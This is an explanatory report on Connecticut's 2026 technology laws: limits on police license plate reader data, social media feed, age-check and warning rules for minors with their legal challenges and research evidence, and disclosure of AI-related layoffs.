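Flock Safety sells plate readers to police departments across Connecticut and lets departments search one another's records. Duff told the General Law Committee that out-of-state departments had accessed Connecticut data "hundreds of thousands of times". He also accused Flock of illegally sharing data with federal immigration officials and of giving Illinois data to Texas officers looking for a woman who had allegedly sought an abortion.

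Stop Flock's *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement*, a post on a campaign website, says an investigation by the news outlet CT Insider prompted the legislation. According to the post, out-of-state agencies searched Connecticut's Flock data thousands of times for reasons such as "ICE" and "immigration". The post misidentifies the act Lamont signed as House Bill 5449, and it is weak evidence for the number of searches because it is a campaigner's summary.

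Flock's representative, Kevin Kane, told the committee that local customers own the data and decide whether to share it. He said the company had never sold customer data, that its filters block searches about immigration or reproductive care, and that federal agencies must ask each community for access.

Kane's account and the reports of immigration searches could both be true. A town may join a large network without knowing how every other department will use it. A filter may also depend on officers giving the real reason for a search, and an officer could avoid it by entering a vague one such as "investigation". These risks are a good argument for limiting access by law instead of relying on the company's settings.

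House Bill 5449 drew overwhelming support from immigration advocates and others at a March hearing, CT Mirror reported, while police representatives warned that it could make crimes harder to solve. Flock said it supported the plate reader rules in SB 4 with "minor clarifications".

### How long agencies may keep plate records

Since October 1, 2026, public agencies and the companies working for them have generally had to delete license plate records within 21 days. The limit also applies to data that an agency gets from someone else.

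*OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5449* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026) describes an earlier compromise that would have let agencies keep records for 30 days but required a warrant in some cases to view them after seven days. The Judiciary Committee's report (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) presented this as a balance between public safety and civil liberties. The final act requires deletion sooner but has no seven-day cutoff, so police can search records without a warrant for up to three weeks. The earlier draft may have offered better protection for drivers who worry more about searches than storage.

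Police may compare license plates with lists of stolen cars or missing people, and look up a plate to find someone with an outstanding warrant. To search in an ordinary criminal investigation, they need reasonable suspicion that someone has committed or is committing an offense, and they must record why they searched. *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026) lists many other permitted uses by public agencies, including parking enforcement and traffic analysis.

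The 21-day limit has several exceptions. Police may keep a record as evidence in an active investigation if a supervisor approves, and towns may keep records for up to 90 days to enforce car taxes. An agency may also keep data it might need to prove that a future violation is a repeat offense that carries a higher penalty. This exception has no time limit, so a parking authority could perhaps keep records of ticketed cars for years.

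Even with these exceptions, the act protects license plate data better than the new privacy rules protect facial recognition data. The facial recognition rule sets no fixed deadline for deletion.

### Sharing and immigration enforcement

The act treats nearby states differently from the rest of the country.

| Who wants the records | May a Connecticut police department share them? |
|---|---|
| Another Connecticut public agency | Yes, but real-time, bulk or automatic access requires a documented request for a specific case |
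| Police in Massachusetts, New York or Rhode Island | Yes, if they promise in writing to follow Connecticut's restrictions |
| Police in another state, or a federal agency | Only with a judge's warrant for the specific data, or to check a possible match in the federal terrorist database |
| A driver who wants the records of her own car | Yes, if the car's other owners and regular users join the request |

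Departments may also join a larger network if every participant signs a declaration that it will follow Connecticut's rules, though this still relies on participants keeping their word. If a Connecticut department suspects that an outside agency has broken the rules, it must tell the state's police training council, which can order every department in the state to stop sharing data with that agency.

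Connecticut agencies may not use plate data for immigration enforcement or help anyone else do so. They also may not use the data to investigate people for abortions or gender-affirming care that is legal in Connecticut, or to identify people engaged in activity protected by the First Amendment, such as peaceful protest. In *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement*, Napack emphasized the limits on sharing data with out-of-state agencies that investigate immigration violations.

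Immigration officers often rely on administrative warrants, which don't meet the act's requirement for a warrant from a judge because their own agency issues them. If a federal judge issued a warrant in a criminal immigration case, the act's ban on helping with immigration enforcement would conflict with its exception for warrants. The police would probably have to comply with the warrant, because a state law cannot override a valid federal court order.

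### Private companies and enforcement

The act restricts public agencies and their contractors, not private companies that run plate readers for themselves. Phelan told the committee that some retailers use and share plate data to fight theft rings, and they can apparently keep doing so. The CTDPA may still limit what a retailer does with plate records it can link to a person, and the ban on selling precise location data might apply if a record shows the driver's location, not just the car's.

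Companies that work for public agencies face stricter terms. Since May 2026, any new or renewed contract must bar the company from selling plate data or sharing it without the agency's written permission for a specific purpose. The original act also required contracts to bar companies from storing one agency's data with another customer's, but section 46 of Public Act 26-76 removed that requirement, as Chen notes. A department with an older multiyear contract doesn't have to add the new terms until renewal, but the October limits on using and keeping data still apply.

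The public can see more of how license plate readers are used than of a shop's face database. The act keeps plate records confidential but generally makes camera locations and search logs public once an agency has removed the plate data. A reporter can therefore check how often other departments search a town's records, and for what stated reasons. Connecticut's Freedom of Information Commission had opposed making all plate data secret because public records had helped expose earlier misuse. Police chiefs supported secrecy to protect people's privacy and safety.

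The Attorney General can sue a contractor that breaks the rules, and a court may impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Individuals can also sue to stop violations by an agency or its contractor, though they can't claim damages in such a case. If they win, the court may make the other side pay their legal fees.

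## Social media rules for minors

SB 5's social media rules for minors take effect on January 1, 2028. Section 39 will bar platforms from giving anyone under 18 a personalized feed without a parent's consent. It will also restrict notifications and contact with strangers, and require a health warning that fills most of the screen. Until 2028, teenagers depend mainly on the CTDPA, whose rules on minors became much stricter on July 1, 2026.

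### What already protects minors

The CTDPA bars companies from selling the data of users aged 13 to 17 or using it for targeted advertising, if the company knows the user's age or willfully ignores it. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Data Privacy and Security* (2026) shows that teenagers could previously lift these limits by consenting, but that nobody can now.

The ban still allows some personalized ads. *Targeted advertising* means ads based on what someone does across unrelated websites and apps, so a video app may apparently choose ads for a 15-year-old based on what she watches on that app.

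Another rule, which may matter more, bars a company that knows it has minors among its users from using "any system design feature to significantly increase, sustain or extend" their use of the service. Autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily visits are obvious candidates. Personalized feeds may also be covered, so the Attorney General could try to act against them before 2028. Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General to Big Tech* reported his guidance on the July rules under a headline calling it illegal to hook children on addictive apps.

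This design rule has no exception for parental consent, but section 39 will let a parent approve a personalized feed. From 2028, a platform could argue that a parent's approval under the newer and more specific law is enough. The state could respond that SB 5 left the older rule in place. The platform probably has the better argument about the feed, but not about features such as autoplay, which section 39 does not mention.

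Apps with direct messaging must also, by default, stop adults from messaging minors they aren't connected to. Email and purely private messaging services are exempt. An app may collect a minor's precise location only if the service strictly needs it, and must show a signal while collecting it.

A minor can require a social media company to hide her account within 15 business days and delete it within 45, or 90 if the request is complex. A parent can do the same for a child under 16, and since July the company can't make the parent open an account first.

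One duty did start in October. By October 1, 2026, every social media platform had to have a policy for handling reports of cyberbullying and an online safety center with information about cyberbullying and mental health services. On the same day, *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (Hagen, 2026) reported that Connecticut would receive money from a settlement with Meta. Advocates still wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill by Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut.

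### Which platforms section 39 covers

A covered platform is any website or app that, as a significant part of its service, recommends or ranks text, images or videos that its users made or shared. Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit clearly qualify. Netflix doesn't, because its users don't supply the films. A podcast app probably doesn't either, since the definition leaves out audio.

The act exempts platforms that mainly help people sell goods, and those that schools use solely for education under a state-required contract. It sets no minimum platform size. New York's rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk, generally exempt platforms with fewer than 5 million monthly users or fewer than 20,000 monthly users who are minors.

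The rules could place an odd burden on small websites. A model railway forum that puts its most popular posts at the top is ranking posts, even if every visitor sees the same order. The feed restriction wouldn't affect it, because the ranking doesn't use anyone's data. But the forum would still have to publish yearly statistics, and to show the health warning to any Connecticut visitor it hadn't reasonably determined to be an adult.

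### Feeds and age checks

Section 39 restricts feeds that use information about the user or the user's device. A platform may show such a feed only if it has used "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to determine that the user is an adult, or if a minor's parent has given verifiable consent. Adults will therefore face age checks too.

Several kinds of ranking remain legal for minors without consent, as the text of SB 5 published by the Connecticut General Assembly sets out.

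| What an app shows a 15-year-old | Does it need a parent's consent? |
|---|---|
| Videos chosen because she watched similar ones | Yes |
| Posts that her friends' accounts suggest she would like | Yes |
| The most popular posts of the day, the same for everyone | No |
| Posts from a singer she follows and has asked to see | No |
| Results for a search she has just typed | No |
| The next video in a series by the same person | No |
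| Private messages from a friend | No |

An app may also consider her privacy settings and technical details of her phone. It may not charge her more or give her worse service because it can't personalize her feed, except where the feed rules require a change.

The act doesn't specify what counts as a reasonable age check. New York's law required the state attorney general to write detailed rules, and Vielkind (2026) described them in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* when they came out in July. Large platforms there must use outside systems to check ages, and the checks can't be limited to government ID. One supplier, Verifymy, scans a person's face or looks up where their email address has been used, for example with a mortgage lender.

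Face scans can reliably tell that a 40-year-old is an adult, but they work badly for people near the age cutoff. In 2024 tests, NIST found that even improved software was off by about three years on average, so a 17-year-old could easily pass for 20.

If a platform makes a proper check and still can't tell whether a user is a minor, it must presume that she is an adult under the feed rule. This spares adults without an ID from losing their feeds, but gives platforms little reason to resolve doubtful cases. A teenager might refuse to cooperate with the check in order to be presumed an adult, though a court would probably decide that a check anyone can skip is not a reasonable method. If the platform later obtains actual knowledge that a user is under 18, it must treat her as a minor.

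The presumption doesn't apply to the health warning. A platform must show the warning to everyone except users it has reasonably determined are not minors, so an adult whose check was inconclusive would get both a personalized feed and the warning. The act also doesn't clearly apply the presumption to the default settings, which could leave a platform liable for failing to protect a teenager it reasonably took for an adult.

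#### What happens to the age-check data

A platform must delete information it collected for an age check immediately after attempting the check, and may not use it for anything else. The same applies to information it collected to obtain a parent's consent. Both rules exempt data that the platform needs to comply with another law.

These rules reduce the risk that a social network will accumulate passport scans, but they don't fit well with the rest of section 39. Platforms must publish average use by age, yet may not use age-check data for anything except checking age. They could calculate the averages from the birthdays users entered at sign-up, but those are often false. It is also unclear whether a platform may keep the result of a check, such as a note that a user is over 18. It presumably may, because otherwise it would have to check the same person every time she opened the app.

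### The default settings

Platforms must apply four default settings to minors' accounts:

- no more than one hour a day of personalized feed
- notifications about recommended posts only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time
- only people the minor is connected to can see her posts, reply to them or message her
- no "sensitive content"

The one-hour limit applies only to the personalized feed, and only after a parent has consented to one, since a minor without that consent gets no personalized feed. Once the hour is over, the minor can apparently keep searching, sending messages and watching the accounts she follows.

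The rule on sensitive content adds little, because it covers only content that the platform already considers a violation of its own standards and should be removing anyway. Looser standards leave less to block, so a company could reduce its duty by relaxing them.

Parents must be able to choose different notification hours or a different daily limit. The act is less clear about whether teenagers can change the defaults themselves. According to a State of Connecticut press release, the original proposal would have required a parent's consent for any change, and Davis Polk reads the enacted version similarly. But users can normally change a default, and the enacted text explicitly requires a parent's consent only for notifications outside the permitted hours. A platform could use this gap to let a 15-year-old turn off the daily limit without a parent's consent. A court would probably reject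 that, because it would make the parental controls almost useless.

### The warning and the yearly figures

The warning must appear in black letters on a white background. It cites the US Surgeon General as warning that social media may benefit some young users but is "associated with" serious harm to their mental health and has not been "proven safe" for them.

When a minor first opens a platform each day, the warning must cover at least 75 percent of the screen for 30 seconds, and the minor cannot dismiss it. After three hours of use that day, and after each further hour, it must cover at least 25 percent of the screen for ten seconds unless the minor closes it sooner. Parents cannot turn the warning off.

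California and New York both have warning laws separate from their feed laws. Davis Polk calls Connecticut unique in requiring a warning, but it compares Connecticut only with the two states' feed laws. California's warning law, due to start in January 2027, requires the same wording as Connecticut's but puts the short warning first and the 30-second one after three hours. Connecticut puts the 30-second warning first, so that warning will reach many more teenagers, including those who open an app for a minute to answer a message.

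From March 1, 2028, platforms must also publish yearly figures for Connecticut:

- how many people used the platform
- for what share of them a parent consented to a personalized feed
- for what share the default settings were on or off
- average daily use, by age and hour of the day

The first report will cover 2027, before the rules begin, so it should show almost nothing about consent or defaults. Its figures on use could still be useful for comparison with those for 2028. According to the State of Connecticut release, the reports would include a count of minors on each platform, but the enacted text requires only a count of all users. Without a count of minors, the share who have a parent's consent will be hard to calculate.

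### A 15-year-old's day in 2028

Ellen Novak's grandson Peter is 15 and uses a video app. The company that runs the app knows his age. His mother has agreed to a personalized feed but has not changed any other setting.

On a school day in February 2028, Peter opens the app at 7:15 a.m. The warning covers three quarters of his screen for 30 seconds, and then he watches recommended videos for 20 minutes. At lunch the app notifies him about a clip he might like, which is allowed because it is after 8 a.m., and he watches for another 15 minutes.

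He reaches his one-hour limit at about 4 p.m. The app must now stop showing him personalized recommendations, so he switches to posts from a skateboarder he follows. He also posts a video, which only his connections can see, and strangers can't message him about it.

By 8 p.m. Peter has spent three hours on the app. The smaller warning appears, and he closes it immediately. After 9 p.m. the app can't notify him about recommended videos, but his phone can still buzz at 11 p.m. when a friend messages him.

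Peter also has an account on a photo app, but his mother never answered its request for consent, so the app can't give him a personalized feed. It also shows him its own 30-second warning. Each platform counts his time separately, so if his mother consented on five apps, he could watch five hours of recommended videos a day.

One of his classmates told the video app that she was 19, and its age check was inconclusive. She has a personalized feed with no time limit, though she still gets the warning every morning.

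### Evidence on feeds, time limits and warnings

The best evidence on personalized feeds comes from adults. During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual personalized one. Over three months, these users spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram than people who kept the usual feed. The experiment measured political attitudes, which barely changed, so it can't show whether teenagers would feel better with a chronological feed. But the results support the legislature's assumption that personalized feeds keep people on an app longer. The chronological feed also contained more posts from untrustworthy sources, so removing personalization doesn't necessarily improve what people see.

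One trial tested almost exactly Connecticut's time limit. Thai and colleagues (2023) asked half of 220 Canadian students aged 17 to 25, all with symptoms of anxiety or depression, to use social media for no more than an hour a day for three weeks. That half cut their use to an average of 78 minutes a day, against 188 for the others, and their satisfaction with their appearance rose by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The gain was modest, and the participants were volunteers who already had symptoms and knew what the experiment was about.

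A limit that teenagers can override seems to have much less effect. TikTok introduced a 60-minute default for minors in 2023, but they could keep watching by entering a passcode. Internal documents exposed by a faulty redaction in a Kentucky lawsuit showed that average use in the company's test fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The effect of Connecticut's default may therefore depend on who can turn it off.

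In a larger experiment, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, some for one week and others for six. The six-week groups scored better than the one-week groups on a measure of happiness, anxiety and depression, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram benefit was concentrated among women under 25, the group in the study closest to teenage girls.

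There is little direct evidence on social media warnings. Grüning and colleagues (2023) studied 280 people who installed one sec, an app that makes users pause before opening a distracting app. Users abandoned 36 percent of their attempts to open distracting apps, and by the sixth week they made 37 percent fewer attempts than in the first. In a separate experiment with 500 people, letting them back out and adding a delay both helped, but a message asking them to reflect did not.

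If this applies to teenagers, the 30-second wait in Connecticut's warning may reduce social media use more than the warning's text does. But people who install the app one sec want to use their phones less, and a 15-year-old who doesn't want to may look away until the warning disappears.

### The dispute over harm

The Surgeon General's 2023 advisory relied partly on a study of 6,595 American adolescents by Riehm and colleagues (2019). Those who used social media for more than three hours a day had about twice the risk of poor mental health. The study followed them over time and accounted for earlier mental health problems, but something else, such as trouble at home, could have caused both the heavy use and the poor mental health.

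Other researchers think the effect is tiny. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being. Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments on social media and mental health and found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that many of these experiments lasted a week or less, when people who cut back may still miss their apps, and that longer experiments tended to show benefits from cutting back.

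Braghieri and colleagues (2022) avoided some of these problems by using Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived at their college. This is good evidence that social media can cause harm, but the Facebook of 2004 had no personalized video feed, and its users were college students.

Most of this evidence points to a small average harm, though a minority could still suffer serious harm. It supports the first half of Connecticut's warning better than critics admit, because "associated with" doesn't mean "causes". The second half is harder to judge, because few products that teenagers use every day have been "proven safe".

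The dispute also affects how judges see these laws. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio on its law requiring parental consent before children under 16 can use social media. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Lobby Fights to Strike Down Ohio, Tennessee Laws* (2026) noted that a trial court had earlier struck the law down. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology blog, complained that the appeals court had begun with "cherry-picked" horror stories and ignored the evidence on the other side.

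### The First Amendment and feeds

The closest case to Connecticut's feed rule concerns California's SB 976, which also requires a parent's consent for personalized feeds and sets a default limit of one hour a day. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, asked Judge Edward Davila to block the law, and he refused on August 5, 2026.

The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to allow as protected expression. Davila distinguished those decisions from personalization. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called a personalized feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He reasoned that a company makes a value judgment when it bans posts about self-harm, but is only predicting what a user will click on when it shows cat videos to someone who watches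 them.

That reasoning has some support in *Moody*, where the Court declined to address feeds that respond solely to users' behavior. But platforms usually combine predictions with their own rules about quality and safety, and a company could show that its engineers deliberately rank some kinds of posts lower.

Mackey (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, argued that teenagers have rights of their own and that even a feed that conveys no message from the company delivers other people's speech to them. The foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief with two other organizations. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) supports the argument. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected California's limits on selling violent video games to minors and doubted that a state could require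 parental consent for speech the state disliked.

Connecticut can argue that section 39 doesn't keep any post from teenagers. They can still search for a post, follow the person who made it or find it on a list of popular posts. That makes the rule easier to defend than Ohio's, which requires consent before a child can use the platform at all. It should also be easier to defend than a Virginia law, which also faces a challenge and by default limits children under 16 to one hour a day on the whole platform.

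In late August, Davila again refused to pause the California law (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). The companies took their case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, in September (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). California filed its defense in October (MediaPost's *California To Court*, 2026).

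New York's feed law will matter more to Connecticut if it is challenged in court, because both states are in the Second Circuit. New York's rules apply from January 2027 and prohibit notifications to minors from midnight to 6 a.m., a much shorter period than Connecticut's. Connecticut will have a year to watch how New York's age checks work before its own begin.

#### Age checks

In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. Weeks later it let Mississippi enforce a much broader law on social media while a lawsuit continued (Connecticut Public, *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect*, 2025). Neither decision settles whether Connecticut's law is constitutional. The Texas ruling depended on minors having no right to see pornography, but they do have a right to see most social media posts. In the Mississippi case,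 Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the order but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Connecticut's age check is less demanding than either. An adult who fails it can still use the platform, and one whose check is inconclusive also keeps the personalized feed.

### The First Amendment and warnings

The health warning is the part of section 39 most likely to fail in court. NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, has sued over similar laws in four states.

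| State | What the law requires | Where the case stood |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Warnings to minors about health effects | Blocked in November 2025; the state appealed |
| Minnesota | A mental health warning, from July 1, 2026 | Both sides still arguing in late July 2026 |
| California | The same words as Connecticut's warning, from January 2027 | NetChoice has sued |
| New York | State-approved warnings on platforms with potentially addictive features | NetChoice sued on November 13, 2026 |

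Judge William Martínez found that Colorado's warning requirement probably violated the First Amendment (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). NetChoice now cites that decision in other cases, including its complaint against Minnesota (NetChoice, 2026) and, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*, its New York case. Eighteen attorneys general from both parties have asked the appeals court to side with Colorado (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado*, May 2026).

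Courts give states more room to require factual statements, as in the case over New York's pricing notice, but the statements must also be uncontroversial. NetChoice argues that the health effects of social media are under "intense scholarly and social debate" (MediaPost, *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026). The studies on harm support that claim.

The statement Connecticut requires is literally true whatever later research finds, because it reports a warning that the Surgeon General did issue. A court might not accept literal truth as sufficient, because a state could then make companies display any disputed claim by first finding an official who had made it.

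In 1996 the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont labeling requirement for milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because the state relied mainly on consumers' curiosity rather than evidence of harm. In 2001 it upheld another Vermont labeling requirement, for products that contain mercury. Connecticut has a stronger health argument than Vermont had for milk, but much weaker evidence than Vermont had for mercury.

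The warning's size may be the bigger problem. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco health warning on advertisements for sugary drinks, partly because the warning had to fill 20 percent of the advertisement. Connecticut's warning must fill 75 percent of the screen for 30 seconds, during which the user can do almost nothing else. The legislature could improve the law's chances in court by making the warning smaller and letting users dismiss it.

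If a court struck down the warning, the rest of section 39 would probably stand, because Connecticut courts generally keep the valid parts of a law when another part is invalid.

### No challenge to Connecticut's law so far

Nobody appears to have challenged section 39. When *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced NetChoice's latest case, the group's website listed 27 cases, none against Connecticut. The people-search companies' lawsuit concerns SB 4 and wouldn't affect the social media rules.

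The late start date probably explains this. NetChoice sued Minnesota about two months before its warning law was due to take effect, and a similar schedule would put a Connecticut case in late 2027. By then the appeals over California's feed law and Colorado's warning law may well have ended. The companies may also have to sue in their own names, as Meta, Google and TikTok did in California after the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2025 that NetChoice couldn't bring part of the case for them. Whether a feed is expression depends on how each company's software works, and a trade group can't easily prove that for all its members.

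## AI training, education and the disclosure of AI-related layoffs

Since October 1, 2026, section 26 of SB 5 has required employers that file a federal mass-layoff notice with Connecticut's Labor Department to disclose whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI or "another technological change". Most of the act's other workforce measures assign tasks to the state, such as offering courses, studying AI's effect on jobs and teaching AI in schools.

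### Which layoffs count

The duty depends on the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, a federal law of 1988 that makes employers with 100 or more full-time workers give 60 days' notice of large layoffs. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN*, a guide for employers, a company must give notice if within 30 days it:

- closes a site or an operating unit, and 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs
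- lays off 50 to 499 full-time workers who make up at least 33 percent of the workforce at one site
- lays off 500 or more full-time workers at one site

Several smaller layoffs within 90 days can also count together, unless the employer shows that they had separate causes.

These thresholds leave out many layoffs that AI might cause. Suppose a Hartford insurer with 2,000 people at its head office replaces 300 claims processors with software. The 300 are only 15 percent of the workforce, so the insurer probably doesn't have to file a notice or disclose anything about AI. If they made up the whole claims department, it might have to, because it would be closing an operating unit. It could avoid the duty altogether by cutting the jobs as people leave instead of laying them off.

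According to Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI*, the duty applies to layoffs that qualify under the federal act. So a smaller employer that voluntarily notifies the state of layoffs probably doesn't have to answer the question about AI.

The employer sends its answer to the Labor Department. SB 5 doesn't require the employer to give it to the workers, although the workers or their union receive the federal notice. The department publishes a list of WARN notices and could probably add the answers, but the act doesn't require it to.

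### What employers must disclose

Section 26 lets the labor commissioner decide the form of the disclosure. In late November 2026 the labor department's guide to layoff notices still listed only the site's address, the date of the layoffs, the number of workers and some contact details. It didn't mention AI, so an employer that relied on it could easily have missed the new duty. An employer that knew about the duty could have added a sentence to its notice.

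SB 5 doesn't define "related". An insurer that replaces claims processors with software should clearly answer yes. The answer is less clear for a company that cuts its marketing staff to pay for AI equipment, or because it expects software to do their work next year, but the ordinary meaning of "related" is broad enough to cover both. A call center that closes because its main client switched to a chatbot is a harder case. The client, not the employer, used the AI, but the call center may still have lost its business to "another technological change".

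The wording also groups AI with all other technology. An employer that answers only "yes" could mean a chatbot or a new packing machine, so the state would learn little about AI. The commissioner could fix this without a new law by asking about AI separately and requiring employers to name the technology.

The section sets no penalty for a false answer or for failing to answer. It also doesn't make a violation an unfair trade practice, although SB 5 does so for violations of its rules on hiring software. Under federal law, employers who fail to warn workers in time owe back pay, but a notice that omits the Connecticut disclosure would still satisfy that law.

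### Why no New York employer has blamed AI

New York was the first state to ask employers about AI-related layoffs. It added a checkbox to its layoff form in March 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Employers tick the box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology.

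California will follow in 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30, 2026. The law applies when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination.

| | New York | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | March 2025 | October 1, 2026 | July 2027 |
| Smallest employer covered | 50 workers | 100 workers | 75 workers |
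| Smallest mass layoff covered | 25 workers | 50 workers | 50 workers |
| Link to technology | It "contributed" | Layoffs are "related" to it | It caused the layoffs |
| Legal basis | State form | Statute | Statute |

New York's thresholds are lower than the federal ones (SHRM, *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025), so its question covers more layoffs than Connecticut's. Yet by May 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to technology (National Law Review, *New York WARN Act*, 2026). Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reported on December 3 that still no notice had done so.

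Technology may have played no part. Employers gave other reasons, such as bankruptcy, lost contracts and relocation. But the question covers every kind of automation, not only AI. If one company in 20 had cut jobs partly because of new technology, and all had answered honestly, the chance that none of the 160 companies would answer yes would be about 1 in 3,700. That result would be reasonably likely with honest answers only if the true share were below about 2 percent.

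National figures suggest that it is higher. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. These figures count jobs, not companies, so a few very large employers may account for most of the cuts.

Vague wording explains part of New York's result. The state changed its form but not its layoff statute, so employers may have thought the question was optional. They may also have been unsure whether it covered minor causes of a layoff or only the main one. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

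Incentives probably explain more, since a company gains nothing by ticking the box and risks bad publicity for replacing staff with AI. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* notes that many companies have celebrated giving customer service, sales and accounting tasks to AI, but that admitting to replacing people could hurt their reputations.

Employers can also have an incentive to overstate AI's role in layoffs, because citing AI makes a company sound stronger and more efficient to investors than citing falling sales. Some employers in Challenger's count may therefore have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The real share is probably well above New York's zero and below Challenger's 21 percent.

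Connecticut's law fixes one of New York's problems by making the disclosure mandatory. It does not change employers' incentives, and an employer that wrongly answers no has little to fear, so Connecticut may well get the same result as New York. It is too early to tell, since an employer that gave 60 days' notice on October 1 could not begin its layoffs until November 30. Giella's comparison of the three states gave results only for New York.

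A New York bill would require more specific disclosures from employers, who would have to describe the tasks they plan to automate and name the software supplier. Willful violations could cost them up to $10,000 a day. Employers would find it harder to avoid a question about tasks than one about the causes of layoffs, because they can't easily deny that software now does a job such as answering phones. In Congress, the bipartisan AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor.

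### AI and entry-level jobs

Even honest layoff notices would miss companies that simply stop hiring beginners.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of such an effect. It uses the payroll records of millions of American workers to compare occupations that AI could affect heavily, such as software development and customer service, with others in the same companies. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew.

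Comparing jobs within the same company rules out some other explanations, such as a bad year for one employer. It doesn't fully rule out changes in particular occupations, such as the end of the pandemic boom in hiring programmers, although the pattern remained when the researchers left out technology companies.

Other studies have found little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1 percent two years after ChatGPT appeared. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, found no clear break in the mix of American occupations since ChatGPT's release.

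These results can all be true, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and could fare worse without changing the averages much. But all three studies used data from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have since become much more capable, so the studies are better evidence about the first wave of chatbots than about the AI agents that companies use now.

The wider job market still looked healthy in late 2026. US employers added 165,000 jobs in October and unemployment was 4.1 percent, according to *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026). Announced job cuts from January through October were 44 percent lower than a year earlier, so AI accounts for a growing share of them.

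Connecticut has ordered its own study from the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy, which must report by January 1, 2027, on AI's likely effect on entry-level jobs, women and groups underrepresented in the workforce. The institute must also plan for several possible levels of AI adoption and recommend how the state should track job losses. In April, the Office of Fiscal Analysis' *OFA Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated that the study would cost $200,000 to $500,000, mainly for a consultant.

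The study is due three months after layoff disclosures began, so it can hardly rely on them. It may be most useful for its advice on what other data to collect. For example, figures on hiring by age and occupation would show whether companies were taking on fewer beginners.

### The Connecticut AI Academy

SB 5 requires the state's Board of Regents for Higher Education to establish a Connecticut AI Academy for Charter Oak State College, a public online college, by December 31, 2026. The college already runs an AI academy. Connecticut Public's *CT launches free AI academy to address workforce demands* (2025) reported that the college launched it with Google in January 2025, when Maroney and Lamont still disagreed about regulating AI but both supported free training.

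Charter Oak State College's *Welcome to the Connecticut Online AI Academy* describes the existing course, which has five weeks of online lessons at two to three hours a week, or 10 to 15 hours in total. Students learn how to write prompts, use AI tools at work and recognize bias, and they finish with a Google AI Essentials badge. The course is free for Connecticut residents aged 18 and older and requires no experience.

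The new academy must serve many more groups. The text of SB 5 published by the Connecticut General Assembly calls for courses or resources for:

- people aged 13 to 20
- small businesses and nonprofits that want to use AI in marketing and management
- workers and job seekers, partly through the state's existing training programs
- schoolteachers and administrators, in consultation with teachers' unions and others

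The board must also develop certificates and badges for people who complete courses. Some of the expansion began before the act passed. In March 2026 Charter Oak State College (2026) announced AI training with the Business-Higher Education Forum and Axim Collaborative for small businesses and school districts.

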